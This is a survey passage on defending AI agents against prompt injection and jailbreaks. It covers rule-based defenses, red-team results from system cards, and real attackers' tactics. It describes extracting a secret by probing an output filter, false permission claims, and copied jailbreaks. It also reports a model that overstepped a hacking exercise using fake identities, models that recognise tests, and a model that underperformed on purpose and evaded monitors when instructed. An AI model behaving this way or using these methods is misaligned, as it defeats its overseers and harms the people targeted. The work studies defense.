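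Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, leave the agent as it is and check each tool call against a list of rules. For the same task, it could work like this:

1. A language model turns the user's request into rules. The agent may read the channel's messages and may send the text "Meeting at 3pm" to any address. Progent blocks everything else.
2. The agent reads the messages.
3. The language model proposes new rules based on what the agent found, for instance that the note may go only to Bob's address.
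4. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, checks whether the new rules allow anything that the old ones did not. If they don't, they take effect at once. If they do, someone has to approve them.

In symbols, new rules P′ replace old rules P without approval only if

calls allowed by P′ ⊆ calls allowed by P

Progent blocks Eve's instruction to send her the user's email because no rule allows it. Adding such a rule would need approval, even if she fools the language model that writes the rules. But Eve could still receive a note meant for Bob by passing off her address as his. The first rules allowed the note to go to any recipient, so restricting it to Eve's address counts as a narrowing and needs no approval. Narisetty and colleagues point out that Progent checks what a tool call contains but not where its contents came from.

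Some tasks can't begin with complete rules. In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list from an email, and the agent learns what the tasks are only when it reads the list. The rules then need new permissions, and someone has to decide whether each one comes from the list or from an attacker. Developers can have a person decide, refuse all new permissions or approve them all. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of rule changes needed approval.

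### What restrictions on actions leave open

Progent and CaMeL both did well against static attacks. Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. According to Narisetty and colleagues' summary, no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded on AgentDojo, and the agent completed 77% of its tasks, compared with 84% without CaMeL. The models also had to process nearly three times as much text with CaMeL.

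An attacker can still do harm through actions that the rules permit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that limits an agent to certain services, including email. An injection can make the agent send private data in a plausible email, and the system will allow it. CaMeL reduces this risk because its policies can depend on where the data came from.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. CaMeL's policies are also limited because each one checks only a single action, just before the agent takes it. Nikolaou and colleagues note that such a policy can't easily express, for example, a security team's requirement that every incident ticket be resolved or passed on before the agent finishes. Their extension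 checks the whole plan before it runs.

Neither defense stops an injection that only changes what the agent writes, such as a planted sentence that makes a summary misleading. CaMeL's designers excluded this kind of harm from their goals. They also demonstrated two ways private information can leak indirectly, one of them through the errors a program raises.

Rules about tools are also harder to write for an agent that has only one tool. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do everything through a command line, including reading files, installing software and contacting other computers. A rule about which tools the agent may use can't separate safe commands from harmful ones, so the rules would have to depend on the text of each command.

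### An adaptive test of Progent

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent against an attacker who knew how it worked. They ran AgentDojo tasks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and used the same model to write Progent's rules. Their adaptive attack tried to make the model write a rule allowing a harmful action by describing the action as a routine step that the user had already authorized.

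| Setting | Attack success without defense | Standard attack on Progent | Adaptive attack on Progent | User tasks completed without defense | User tasks completed with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The last column is for the standard attack. Progent held up, but the adaptive attack was weak and did worse on average than the standard one, perhaps because its gentler wording was less likely to make the agent act. An attacker who picked the better attack for each setting would have averaged 4.8%.

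The workspace results can't be used to judge Progent's security, because no attack worked there even without it. In the Slack setting, the agent completed fewer than half as many of the user's tasks with Progent, so attacks may have succeeded less often partly because the agent was getting less done. The best evidence comes from the banking setting, where the attack success rate fell from 19.0% to 1.9% while the agent completed as many tasks as it did without Progent.

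The test covered only eight user tasks per setting. The team ran it three times with similar results, but always on the same tasks, so the repeats don't show how Progent would do on others. They tried one hand-written attack, with no automated search, and left an attack that uses only permitted actions for their next study. Their company, LaunchSafe, builds its security tools on this type of defense. Progent's designers had earlier reported similar rates, from about 0.5% to 4.2%, for their own adaptive attacks.

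### Output filtering

An April 2026 study, *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, tested a much simpler safeguard in ordinary code. A team from the security company Swept AI and the University of Michigan put three secrets, including an access token, in a chatbot's instructions. An automated attacker sent ten messages per round for up to 500 rounds to try to extract them, refining the messages that had leaked the most. These attacks came from the user, not from planted text, so the study doesn't test whether an agent can resist injections in what it reads.

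No defense had given up all the secrets after 25 rounds, but five broke later:

| Defense | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Filter on incoming messages | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Instructions ranked by priority | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end | 277 |

The output filter blocks any response that contains text from the chatbot's instructions. It leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks, some of which also faced all the other defenses. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would be 30,000, so the total may be for one of the two configurations.)

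The perfect score follows largely from how the team defined a leak. Their scoring program looked for exact copies of the secrets, the chatbot's name or long phrases from its instructions, the same things the filter blocks. Neither program would have detected a secret that the model spelled backward or put into a code. The attacker also used the scoring program's results to decide which messages to refine, so drawing out an encoded secret would not have improved a message's score. The paper acknowledges that encoding and paraphrase can evade the filter.

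An attacker can also learn from what the filter blocks. Suppose the secret is a four-digit code. The attacker asks the chatbot to repeat a list of half the possible codes. If the filter blocks the response, the secret is on the list; otherwise, it is in the other half. The attacker halves the remaining codes each time and finds the secret in at most 14 messages, even though the filter never lets it through. A long random key is harder to find this way, unless the filter also blocks short fragments, which the attacker could then guess one at a time.

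The paper concludes that every defense that relied on the model eventually broke. Each one did break when tested separately, but when the team combined them all, without the output filter, only 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked anything, and the worst leak scored 0.10. An exact copy of any secret would have scored 0.30, so none of the 23 leaks could have contained one.

The team also recommends keeping secrets out of the chatbot's instructions. If separate code holds the access token and uses it when the chatbot calls a tool, the chatbot never sees the token and can't reveal it in any form.

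## Tests of released models by people and automated attackers

The main evidence of how well a released model resists attacks is usually the developer's own tests, published in a system card, a long document released with the model. A card may report results against static attacks, repeated attempts and adaptive attackers within a few pages, all as similar-looking percentages.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describe their attackers in enough detail to tell them apart. Newer models are already out, including the two announced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

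| Model and test | What the attacker could do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, harmful requests | Static: a fixed list in seven languages | Harmless answers to 96.3% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan injections | Static and repeated: up to 15 tries from a fixed list | 2.0% chance of success |
| Opus 5, Shade, coding | Adapted to earlier models, then 200 tries per scenario | 0.56% of tries, 13 of 40 scenarios |
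| Opus 5, Shade, computer use | Adaptive: tuned on the test scenarios, 200 tries each | 0.54% of tries, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Opus 5, browser use | Injections by professional red-teamers, 10 tries each | 3.7% of tries, 11 of 129 scenarios |
| Opus 5, help with cyberattacks | Adaptive: 400 calls with feedback | "Very low" success rate |
| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreak prompts | Static: a fixed list | Refused more often than earlier models |
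| GPT-6 Astra, jailbreak conversations | Adaptive: reads replies and changes strategy | Safer than earlier models |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-Red injections | Automated attacker related to the one used in training | 0.21% of attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan injections | Static and repeated: up to 15 tries from a longer list | 8.5% chance of success |

The four injection results for Opus 5 come from tests in which the model reasoned before acting and did not have the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds to its products.

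System cards increasingly report tests against stronger attackers. The card for GPT-5.2, an older model, reported results on known prompt injection attacks and an academic set of jailbreaks, from which OpenAI removed the examples that all its models already handled safely.

### Gray Swan's fixed list

Gray Swan, a company that runs attack competitions, built its prompt injection benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several developers. Participants looked for injections that would make an agent do something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The 28 scenarios cover coding, computer use and other tools. After removing duplicates, the testers kept 1,130 attacks that had worked well across several models.

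Every new model then faces the same attacks, so the benchmark is static. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and at least one of 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For Opus 4.8, the previous model in the series, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. The 15-attempt rates measure the effect of repetition, since no attempt uses anything that earlier ones revealed.

The people who wrote the attacks adapted them to models other than Opus 5. Anthropic notes that the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable because competitors had attacked that model. The list includes injections that people refined against Gemini. Attacks that succeed against one model often work less well on others, as Jain and colleagues found when they replayed successful inputs. Choosing attacks that had worked on several models reduces this problem but can't remove it.

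Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 and OpenAI's 8.5% for Astra come from different lists of attacks. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks, some from a later competition, and ran Astra with its safeguards on. The choice of list affects the result. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model in both cards, had a failure rate within 15 attempts of 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Opus 5 may well be more robust than Astra, but we can't tell by how much from these two figures.

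### Why 100 attempts did not always succeed

Failure rates for different numbers of attempts also show whether a model is slightly weak everywhere or very weak in a few places. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for an older Claude model on a Gray Swan benchmark. One strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 33.6% and 100 attempts 63%. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the last two rates would have been

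1 − 0.953¹⁰ ≈ 38% and 1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

The first prediction is close, but the second is far too high. As in CAISI's test of repeated attacks, nearly every attempt must have failed in some scenarios, while attacks in others succeeded easily.

All three figures fit a simple model in which the attacks never work in 37% of scenarios and each attempt has a 7.5% chance of working in the other 63%. The chance of at least one success is then 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten, and almost exactly 63% after 100. Other mixtures would fit too, so this doesn't prove that 37% of the scenarios were safe. But an attacker facing a resistant scenario would probably need a different kind of attack, which a static list can't supply.

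GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same pattern. Its 3.1% failure rate at one attempt would grow to 38% over 15 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 20.0%. Opus 5's 0.2% rate at one attempt would grow to 3.0%, compared with a measured 2.0%, though rounding in the 0.2% figure could account for most of that gap.

### Shade and the browser test

The Opus 5 card says that fixed datasets can give "a false sense of security," citing Nasr and colleagues. It describes a second group of tests as adaptive. Two of these use Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its injections by combining search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers.

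Gray Swan's attacker had adapted to the coding test's 40 scenarios by practicing on them against earlier models, but it had not trained against Opus 5 before Anthropic ran it on that model. This matters because, in Google's tests described earlier, Gemini 2.5 resisted attacks made for its predecessor much better than it resisted some of the new attacks made for it.

About 45 of the 8,000 attempts on Opus 5 succeeded, or 0.56%. But those successes covered 13 of the 40 scenarios, so an attacker with 200 tries at each scenario succeeded in about a third of them. Readers could reasonably draw opposite conclusions from this test, depending on whether they care about a single attempt or a persistent attacker. For Opus 4.8, 7.03% of attempts succeeded, covering 23 scenarios.

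Anthropic also ran the test with probes, which inspect what a tool returns and flag likely injections before the model acts. The probes cut the number of scenarios broken on Opus 5 from 13 to 4. On Mythos 5, a more capable model, the number rose from 8 to 11. The probes are unlikely to have made Mythos 5 easier to attack, so the rise is probably due to chance. Differences of a few scenarios are therefore weak evidence of a real effect.

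The computer-use test is closer to a full adaptive attack because Shade optimized directly against the test cases. Shade broke one of the 14 scenarios. All of its roughly 15 successes in 2,800 attempts came from that scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. Because the test had only 14 scenarios, Shade might be able to break anywhere from under 1% to about a third of similar scenarios.

The browser test used 129 environments containing injections by professional red-teamers. Anthropic calls the test adaptive, but its description suggests that the attacks were already in place before each model was tested. One set of safeguards, called auto mode, keeps the probes that check incoming data and adds a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. With auto mode on, none of the ten attempts in any environment succeeded against Opus 5. If the environments are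 a fair sample, this result means the true share of breakable environments is probably below 2.3%. That bound applies to attacks like those in the test, and someone who studied both safeguards might write different ones.

Models also rank differently across the tests. On Gray Swan's fixed list, Mythos 5 had a failure rate of 2.6% within 15 attempts, compared with 5.9% for Sonnet 5, a smaller Claude model. In the browser test without safeguards, attacks succeeded on 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5 and 0.9% against Sonnet 5. A month earlier, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. Someone who relied on that benchmark to choose a model for browser work would have chosen the more vulnerable of the two, at least if they ran it without safeguards.

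Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests deliberately favor the attacker. Real attackers usually don't know the system's details, and a defender would have many chances to notice 200 attempts. As with the tests by Nasr and colleagues, this argument applies less to attackers who can practice on a similar agent of their own.

### GPT-Red

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI trained its automated attacker, a model called GPT-Red, through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against opponents that improve alongside it. OpenAI then uses GPT-Red to train the models it releases, much as adversarial training uses attacks to train image classifiers.

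GPT-Red makes direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, and indirect ones, the planted injections discussed so far. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 0.01% and 0.21%.

Astra's failure rate on indirect attacks was therefore about 18 times lower than Sol's. On Gray Swan's attacks, which came from public competitions, it was only about three times lower, at 8.5% compared with Sol's 27.0%. The two tests count failures differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, this is the pattern to expect if training against GPT-Red improved Astra's resistance to GPT-Red's attacks more than its resistance to injections in general.

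The three versions of GPT-5.6 ranked in opposite orders on two tests. In OpenAI's test against GPT-Red's indirect attacks, Luna did best (2.94%), followed by Terra (3.32%) and Sol (3.77%). In Anthropic's run of the Gray Swan benchmark, failure rates within 15 attempts were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. The differences in OpenAI's test are small, but a developer who relied on it alone would not have known that Luna was the weakest of the three on attacks written by competitors.

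OpenAI deals with this problem in its jailbreak tests by keeping some attackers out of training. One of these attackers wrote half of the prompts in the static set. The adaptive attackers, which converse with the model and change strategy after each answer, were also held out and differed considerably from those used in training. When an attacker gets n attempts, the model succeeds only if it resists all n. This is stricter than averaging over attempts, and it measures what matters to a persistent attacker, which is whether any attempt works. Astra did better than earlier models on this test.

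Comparisons between old and new models on the static set are less informative because the attackers wrote those prompts to get past GPT models, so OpenAI expected its earlier models to do badly on them. OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak evaluations, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If that set was also built from attacks that had beaten earlier models, some of the gap comes from how the attacks were chosen.

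### Thousands of attacks, few ideas

An automated attacker can produce thousands of successful attacks without finding many different weaknesses. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes a study from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH that compared two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and produced 4,282.

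The researchers then trained the same small model on each collection and tested both versions with three unfamiliar attacks. The most successful attack hijacked the PISmith version in 19 of 40 tasks and the RL-Hammer version in 11. Chance could explain part of this gap, but the larger collection produced the weaker defense in three of the four setups they tried.

The researchers attribute this at least partly to the tools rewording a few tricks, as He et al.'s training attacker did. Both tools reward variety but measure it by differences in wording, and RL-Hammer could score well on this measure by changing capital letters. The researchers' own system measures variety by technique instead. Static injections succeeded against agents trained this way less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers that rewrote their injections for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks.

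A system card that reports thousands of automated attacks may therefore cover only a few ideas. Agents could widen the search by writing new attack algorithms, as they did in *Claudini*, because this changes the method that produces the attacks as well as the attacks themselves.

### Disguises, persuasion and search

An outside study has compared static and adaptive jailbreaks on released Claude models at large scale. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, in a version from June, and later added Fable 5.1. An open model without safety training played the attacker and pursued 7,826 harmful requests. It saw only the text that the target returned. Franco used four kinds of attack:

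- Static disguises encode the request, split it into pieces, or wrap it in a role-play or an encyclopedia article. The study applied six to every request.
- A persuasive rewording presents the request as, for instance, a matter of professional authority. The attacker writes it once, without seeing any replies.
- PAIR rewrites a prompt after each refusal.
- TAP, which Google also used against Gemini, searches a tree of prompts.

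An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

| Attack | Learns from replies | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static disguises | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
| Persuasive rewording | No | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| PAIR | Yes | 7.7% | 4.7% (partial test) | Not tested |
| TAP | Yes | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

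A developer who tested only the disguises would have concluded that Opus 4.8 was almost impossible to jailbreak. The contrast is slightly smaller than it looks, because each disguise is a single prompt, whereas TAP's settings allow about two dozen prompts per request. The six disguises together succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests on Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% for TAP. TAP's extra attempts could explain part of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it.

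The study's results support the conclusion that rewording a request works much better than disguising it. This is narrower than the study's own conclusion that adaptive attacks caused most of the damage. On Fable 5.1, one persuasive rewording did nearly as well as the whole tree search (TAP), although it used no feedback. About half of TAP's successes on the two Fable models came at the first step, where a tree search normally writes its prompts before seeing any reply. Feedback helped, especially against Fable 5, but much of the advantage came from having a capable model write the prompts.

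Fable 5's attack success rates are lower because it declines to answer more often. It gave no answer to 44% of the persuasion and TAP attacks, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the TAP attacks that did get an answer, the success rates were similar, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. The protection is still real, since an attack that gets an empty answer has failed.

Newer models were not always safer. Across persuasion and TAP attacks, the success rate fell from 5.8% on Opus 4.8 to 2.7% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacker model in the last round, which may explain some of the rise, and has not rerun Fable 5 with it. The ranking also depends on how many judges must agree that an attack succeeded. If all five had to agree, the rates would be 1.4%, 0.8% and 4.1%, respectively. If one were enough, Opus 4.8 would be slightly worse than Fable 5.1.

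Each model was weakest in a different category: phishing and ransomware for Opus 4.8 (26.7%), misinformation for Fable 5 (21.7%) and psychological manipulation for Fable 5.1 (45.6%). An attacker who can switch between models can therefore succeed more often than any one model's average suggests.

### People looking for jailbreaks

Automated attackers cost little to run and can run continuously, but in the 500-person competition described earlier, the participants together succeeded in scenarios where an automated search had failed. Developers therefore also pay people to attack their models.

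For Opus 5, Anthropic concentrated this testing on help with cyberattacks. Its internal test used a language model that imitates a human red-teamer. This attacker could make 400 calls to Opus 5, see which requests the safeguards had blocked, and rewind the conversation to try another approach. Each task had a concrete goal, such as encrypting the files on a simulated victim's computer. A program checked whether the attacker had achieved it, so the results didn't depend on an unreliable judge.

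Three outside companies then attacked the same safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using prompts specific to that task.
- 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. Its automated attacker had not succeeded either.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker made 150 attempts per task and completed none.

The longer a jailbreak would take to find, the less a failed search shows. Suppose a general jailbreak exists and skilled testers need 200 hours on average to find it, with the same chance of success in every hour. A search of 116 hours would miss it about 56% of the time. These results are good evidence against a jailbreak that takes an afternoon to find, but much weaker evidence against one that takes a month. Anthropic doesn't expect Trajectory Labs' prompts to transfer easily to other tasks, but an attacker who wants only one outcome doesn't need a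 general method.

Earlier Anthropic cards also reported on a live bounty, in which participants attacked the newest model directly. The Opus 5 bounty was not ready when Anthropic published that model's card, so the card lacked results from a large group of people who could adapt their injections to that model.

Testers also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Shortly after Fable 5's release in June 2026, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak and pointed to its classifiers and extensive red-teaming. Fable has strong safeguards for subjects such as cybersecurity, so an unusual answer on another subject may not mean that anyone has defeated them.

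Anthropic now rates jailbreaks on four scales: how much they add to what an attacker could already do, how many tasks they work on, how little effort they take to use, and how easy they are to find. A jailbreak that scores high on all four is critical. Anthropic reports no evidence of a critical jailbreak for Opus 5 or Fable 5, and its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports none. These statements don't rule out other jailbreaks, so they are compatible with the 620 harmful answers that Franco got from Fable 5 and the 1,282 from Fable 5.1 by attacking individual requests.

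### Models that recognize a test

All these results assume that a model behaves in a test as it would in ordinary use, which is less certain if it can recognize the test. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reports that the model used fake identities to submit malicious code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. In October, the institute reported that newer Claude models attacked less when it replayed the scenario with them, but more often said they were being tested. The newer models may be safer or better at recognizing the exercise.

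Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as tests. If it correctly classifies 90% of tests, testers will measure a misbehavior rate of 1%. If its successor correctly classifies 99%, they will measure 0.1% and report a tenfold improvement, although nothing has changed for users. The usual roles are reversed, since the testers' methods are fixed and the model adapts.

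cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. A judge model classified 43% of transcripts as cases where Mythos 5.2 had treated the situation as a test and let that shape a real choice. The figure was between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this changes the model's behavior, or in which direction, so readers can't correct for it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

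In a control evaluation, testers tell a model to misbehave and measure whether the safeguards catch it. The result depends less on whether the model thinks the situation is real than it does in ordinary alignment tests. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors that read its written reasoning, Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed. In OpenAI's ordinary alignment tests, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor.

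## Whether real attackers adapt

Most of the attackers described so far were researchers, paid testers or programs they wrote. Criminals may be less persistent. If most criminals try something simple and give up when it fails, a defense that stops simple attacks prevents much of the harm, and an adaptive test that breaks the defense understates its value.

### Phishing without gradients

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) draw on the experience of companies as well as universities to make this argument. They treat security as an economic problem in which attackers choose the cheapest method that works and companies prepare for the attacks they are most likely to face. An attack that is devastating in a paper may never be used if something easier achieves the same goal.

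Their main evidence comes from a commercial detector that recognizes phishing pages, such as fake login pages, by their appearance. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about 9,174 pages. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these to find 100 that attackers might have designed to fool it. The attacker had changed the style of the company's name on 25 of the 100, blurred a logo on 23, and cropped an image on 20, and some pages combined several tricks. None of these tricks requires computing a gradient, and phishers have used such tricks for decades against software that reads text in images.

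Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that only the attackers could confirm how they made the pages. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024), which reused the 100 pages, makes the same point. The sample also contains only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would exclude any attack that made the detector confident that a page was harmless.

Real systems also make it harder for attackers to adapt. Facebook checks for spam in four layers, which look for automation, fake or stolen accounts, unusual activity and finally forbidden content. Spammers who get blocked usually can't tell which layer caught them, and the same post may get different responses at different times. Sending thousands of test posts would look like automation. Researchers who attack a content classifier in isolation get feedback that a spammer would not.

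*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) goes further, using a cost model to argue that such attacks are improbable in most business settings. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems that detect network intrusions, where outsiders can't see the model's gradients and aren't meant to query it.

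### Simple attacks can be adaptive

Attackers can adapt without computing gradients. A phisher who blurs a logo, for example, probably expects software to read it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who adapts to the detector by making random changes to a file and keeping whichever works best.

Apruzzese and colleagues describe a 2021 contest in which contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to get past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. They could see each detector's score but not how it worked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners relied on detailed knowledge of web pages and used 320 queries. A contestant working alone used 608 queries but finished in 12 days, a month before the winners did.

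In a 2020 contest for malware detectors, the winning defense included a layer meant to catch attackers who repeatedly queried the detector. It stopped 77% of the malware that contestants submitted overall, but none of the winning attacker's. That attacker got all 50 of their samples past every detector in the contest by hiding each one inside another program.

Contestants have prizes to win, so they may try harder than criminals do. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied actual phishing in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*. Over ten months, they collected messages that had got past all of the filters at five companies and were reported by users. They had to build a tool to analyze the messages because many attackers use cloaking, which shows a harmless page to security software and the real one to the victim. They report that sophisticated evasion is becoming more common.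 Their sample contains only attacks that got through, so it can't show what share of phishers use these techniques.

### What criminals typed

In August 2026, Cisco's threat intelligence group, Talos, published an analysis of attackers' AI prompt logs. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini keep these logs on the computers they run on. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online.

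Talos found no sophisticated encoding or elaborate jailbreaks. Most attackers claimed permission, for example by saying they owned the target or were taking part in a security contest or a bug bounty (a program that pays people to report flaws). The models often accepted this without proof. Some attackers split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces, and one stored a general claim of authorization in the model's memory so it would apply to every later session.

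These logs support the claim that real attackers use simple methods, but not the further claim that stopping those methods would be enough. Because the simple methods worked, the attackers had no reason to try harder ones, so the logs provide little evidence about how many could have done so.

Talos's logs came from attackers who had left them exposed. These attackers are probably more careless than average, and careful ones may not appear at all. Talos presents case studies and doesn't give the share of attackers who used each method. It also couldn't always tell criminals from legitimate security testers, since both may say they have permission.

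### After a refusal

Some of the Talos cases do show what attackers did when a model refused. One man was building a system to email tens of millions of addresses, supposedly to find out which were still in use. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up for his service, so a message about their "account" would be deceptive. He argued that the mailing was legal, but the model still objected. He then said that the recipients were former users, and the model withdrew its objection. It even suggested an innocent explanation for why the names of his data files pointed to other companies.

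He needed no technical skill, because the model's refusal included what was wrong with his request and he added a claim that fixed it. Chatbots give attackers much more feedback than Facebook's spam system does, since they respond at once and their refusals often include a reason. Evidence from spam filters may therefore understate how easily people can adapt to a chatbot.

Another attacker wanted to find weaknesses in applications that run inside the messaging service Telegram. When the model refused to help, he spent a long time trying to persuade it, then switched to an uncensored model that did the work. In at least one case, his AI agent copied an application's database, with records of more than 1,300 users. A test of the first model would have counted its refusal as a success, which it was in a narrow sense, but the refusal made the victims no safer because the attacker switched models.

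Not everyone adapted well. One man with little programming knowledge had a model build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object only after it had delivered a basic version, and it kept objecting even though he repeatedly insisted that the machines involved were his own. Talos thinks he already controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. Stronger safeguards at the start might have stopped him, at least while he used that model.

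Google has seen attackers change their methods too. As of January 2025, it had found only a "handful" of low-effort attempts to jailbreak Gemini with publicly known prompts, according to Computer Weekly. By November, Google Cloud reported that attackers were posing as students in security contests or as researchers to get information that Gemini would otherwise withhold. Sandra Joyce, Google's head of threat intelligence, described one attacker who adopted the contest story after a refusal and then kept using it. Oasis Security's *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026) also reports jailbreak attempts and repeated rewording of prompts, in logs from an intrusion that took about 150 gigabytes of data.

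These cases show that some criminals adapt after a refusal, but not how many, because developers rarely publish counts of the people who gave up. The changes were also mostly small, and they seem to have been enough. Nobody in these reports ran anything like the 800-query search that Nasr and colleagues used.

### Copying someone else's jailbreak

An unskilled attacker can also benefit from someone else's adaptation. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested this in May for FAR.AI, a safety research organization. They tried requests about cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

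The model refused every request when asked directly. A jailbreak that someone had posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on every request without changes and took about 15 minutes to use. Two other attacks, which took 45 and 150 minutes, each succeeded 99.6% of the time. The jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Attacker's time | Success |
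|---|---|---|
| Direct request | Not given | 0% |
| Jailbreak copied from social media | 15 minutes | 100% |
| False claim of special authority | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Opening words written into the model's answer | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The average attacker's skill therefore matters less than it seems to, because others can copy a method once one person discovers it. Automated attackers reduce the skill and cost needed to discover one. But copying doesn't always work, as Jain and colleagues' replays showed, and the high rate for DeepSeek may reflect how closely its two models are related. In one of the early cases that Google found, a group copied public prompts into Gemini and got some simple code, but Gemini refused a follow-up request.

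DeepSeek's failure is also a weak argument for adaptive testing in particular, because a static attack set that included last year's public jailbreaks would have revealed it. The developer had reason to run such a test, since Fortune (2025) had reported that DeepSeek's R1 model failed against all 50 common jailbreak prompts in an outside test. Adaptive tests are needed to find jailbreaks that nobody has posted yet. Finding them before release matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer can't fix copies that people already have. A company that runs its model on its own servers can block a jailbreak once it becomes known, although some people may have used it by then.

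### When stopping 99% is enough

Suppose a defense faces 10,000 attempts, stops 99% of them and lets 100 through. Whether that is a good result depends on the harm.

The defense may be excellent against mass fraud. Suppose each attempt is a scam message that costs 10 cents to send and earns the scammer $5 on average if it gets through. Without the defense, the scammer spends $1,000 and takes in $50,000. With it, the same messages bring in only $500, which is less than they cost to send. The defense has prevented 99% of the losses, and may prevent the rest by giving the scammer a reason to stop. Apruzzese and colleagues make a similar point about spam, which earns so little per post that spammers have to post in bulk, which makes them easier to catch.

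A scammer who can adapt might find a new wording that gets half the messages through. Those messages would bring in $25,000, so the scammer would profit if finding the wording cost less than $24,000. Someone who copies the wording pays almost nothing for it. The value of the defense therefore depends on how much it costs to get past, which a static test doesn't measure. An adaptive test that records the time and money spent gives an estimate of that cost. A defense that eventually breaks can still be worth having if breaking it costs more than the scam would earn.

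Help with a biological weapon is different because a single success could kill a great many people. If 10,000 people ask for such help and 100 get a useful answer, the 9,900 refusals do little to offset the danger. Keeping the chance of even one success below 1% across 10,000 independent attempts would require each attempt to have no more than about a one in a million chance of succeeding.

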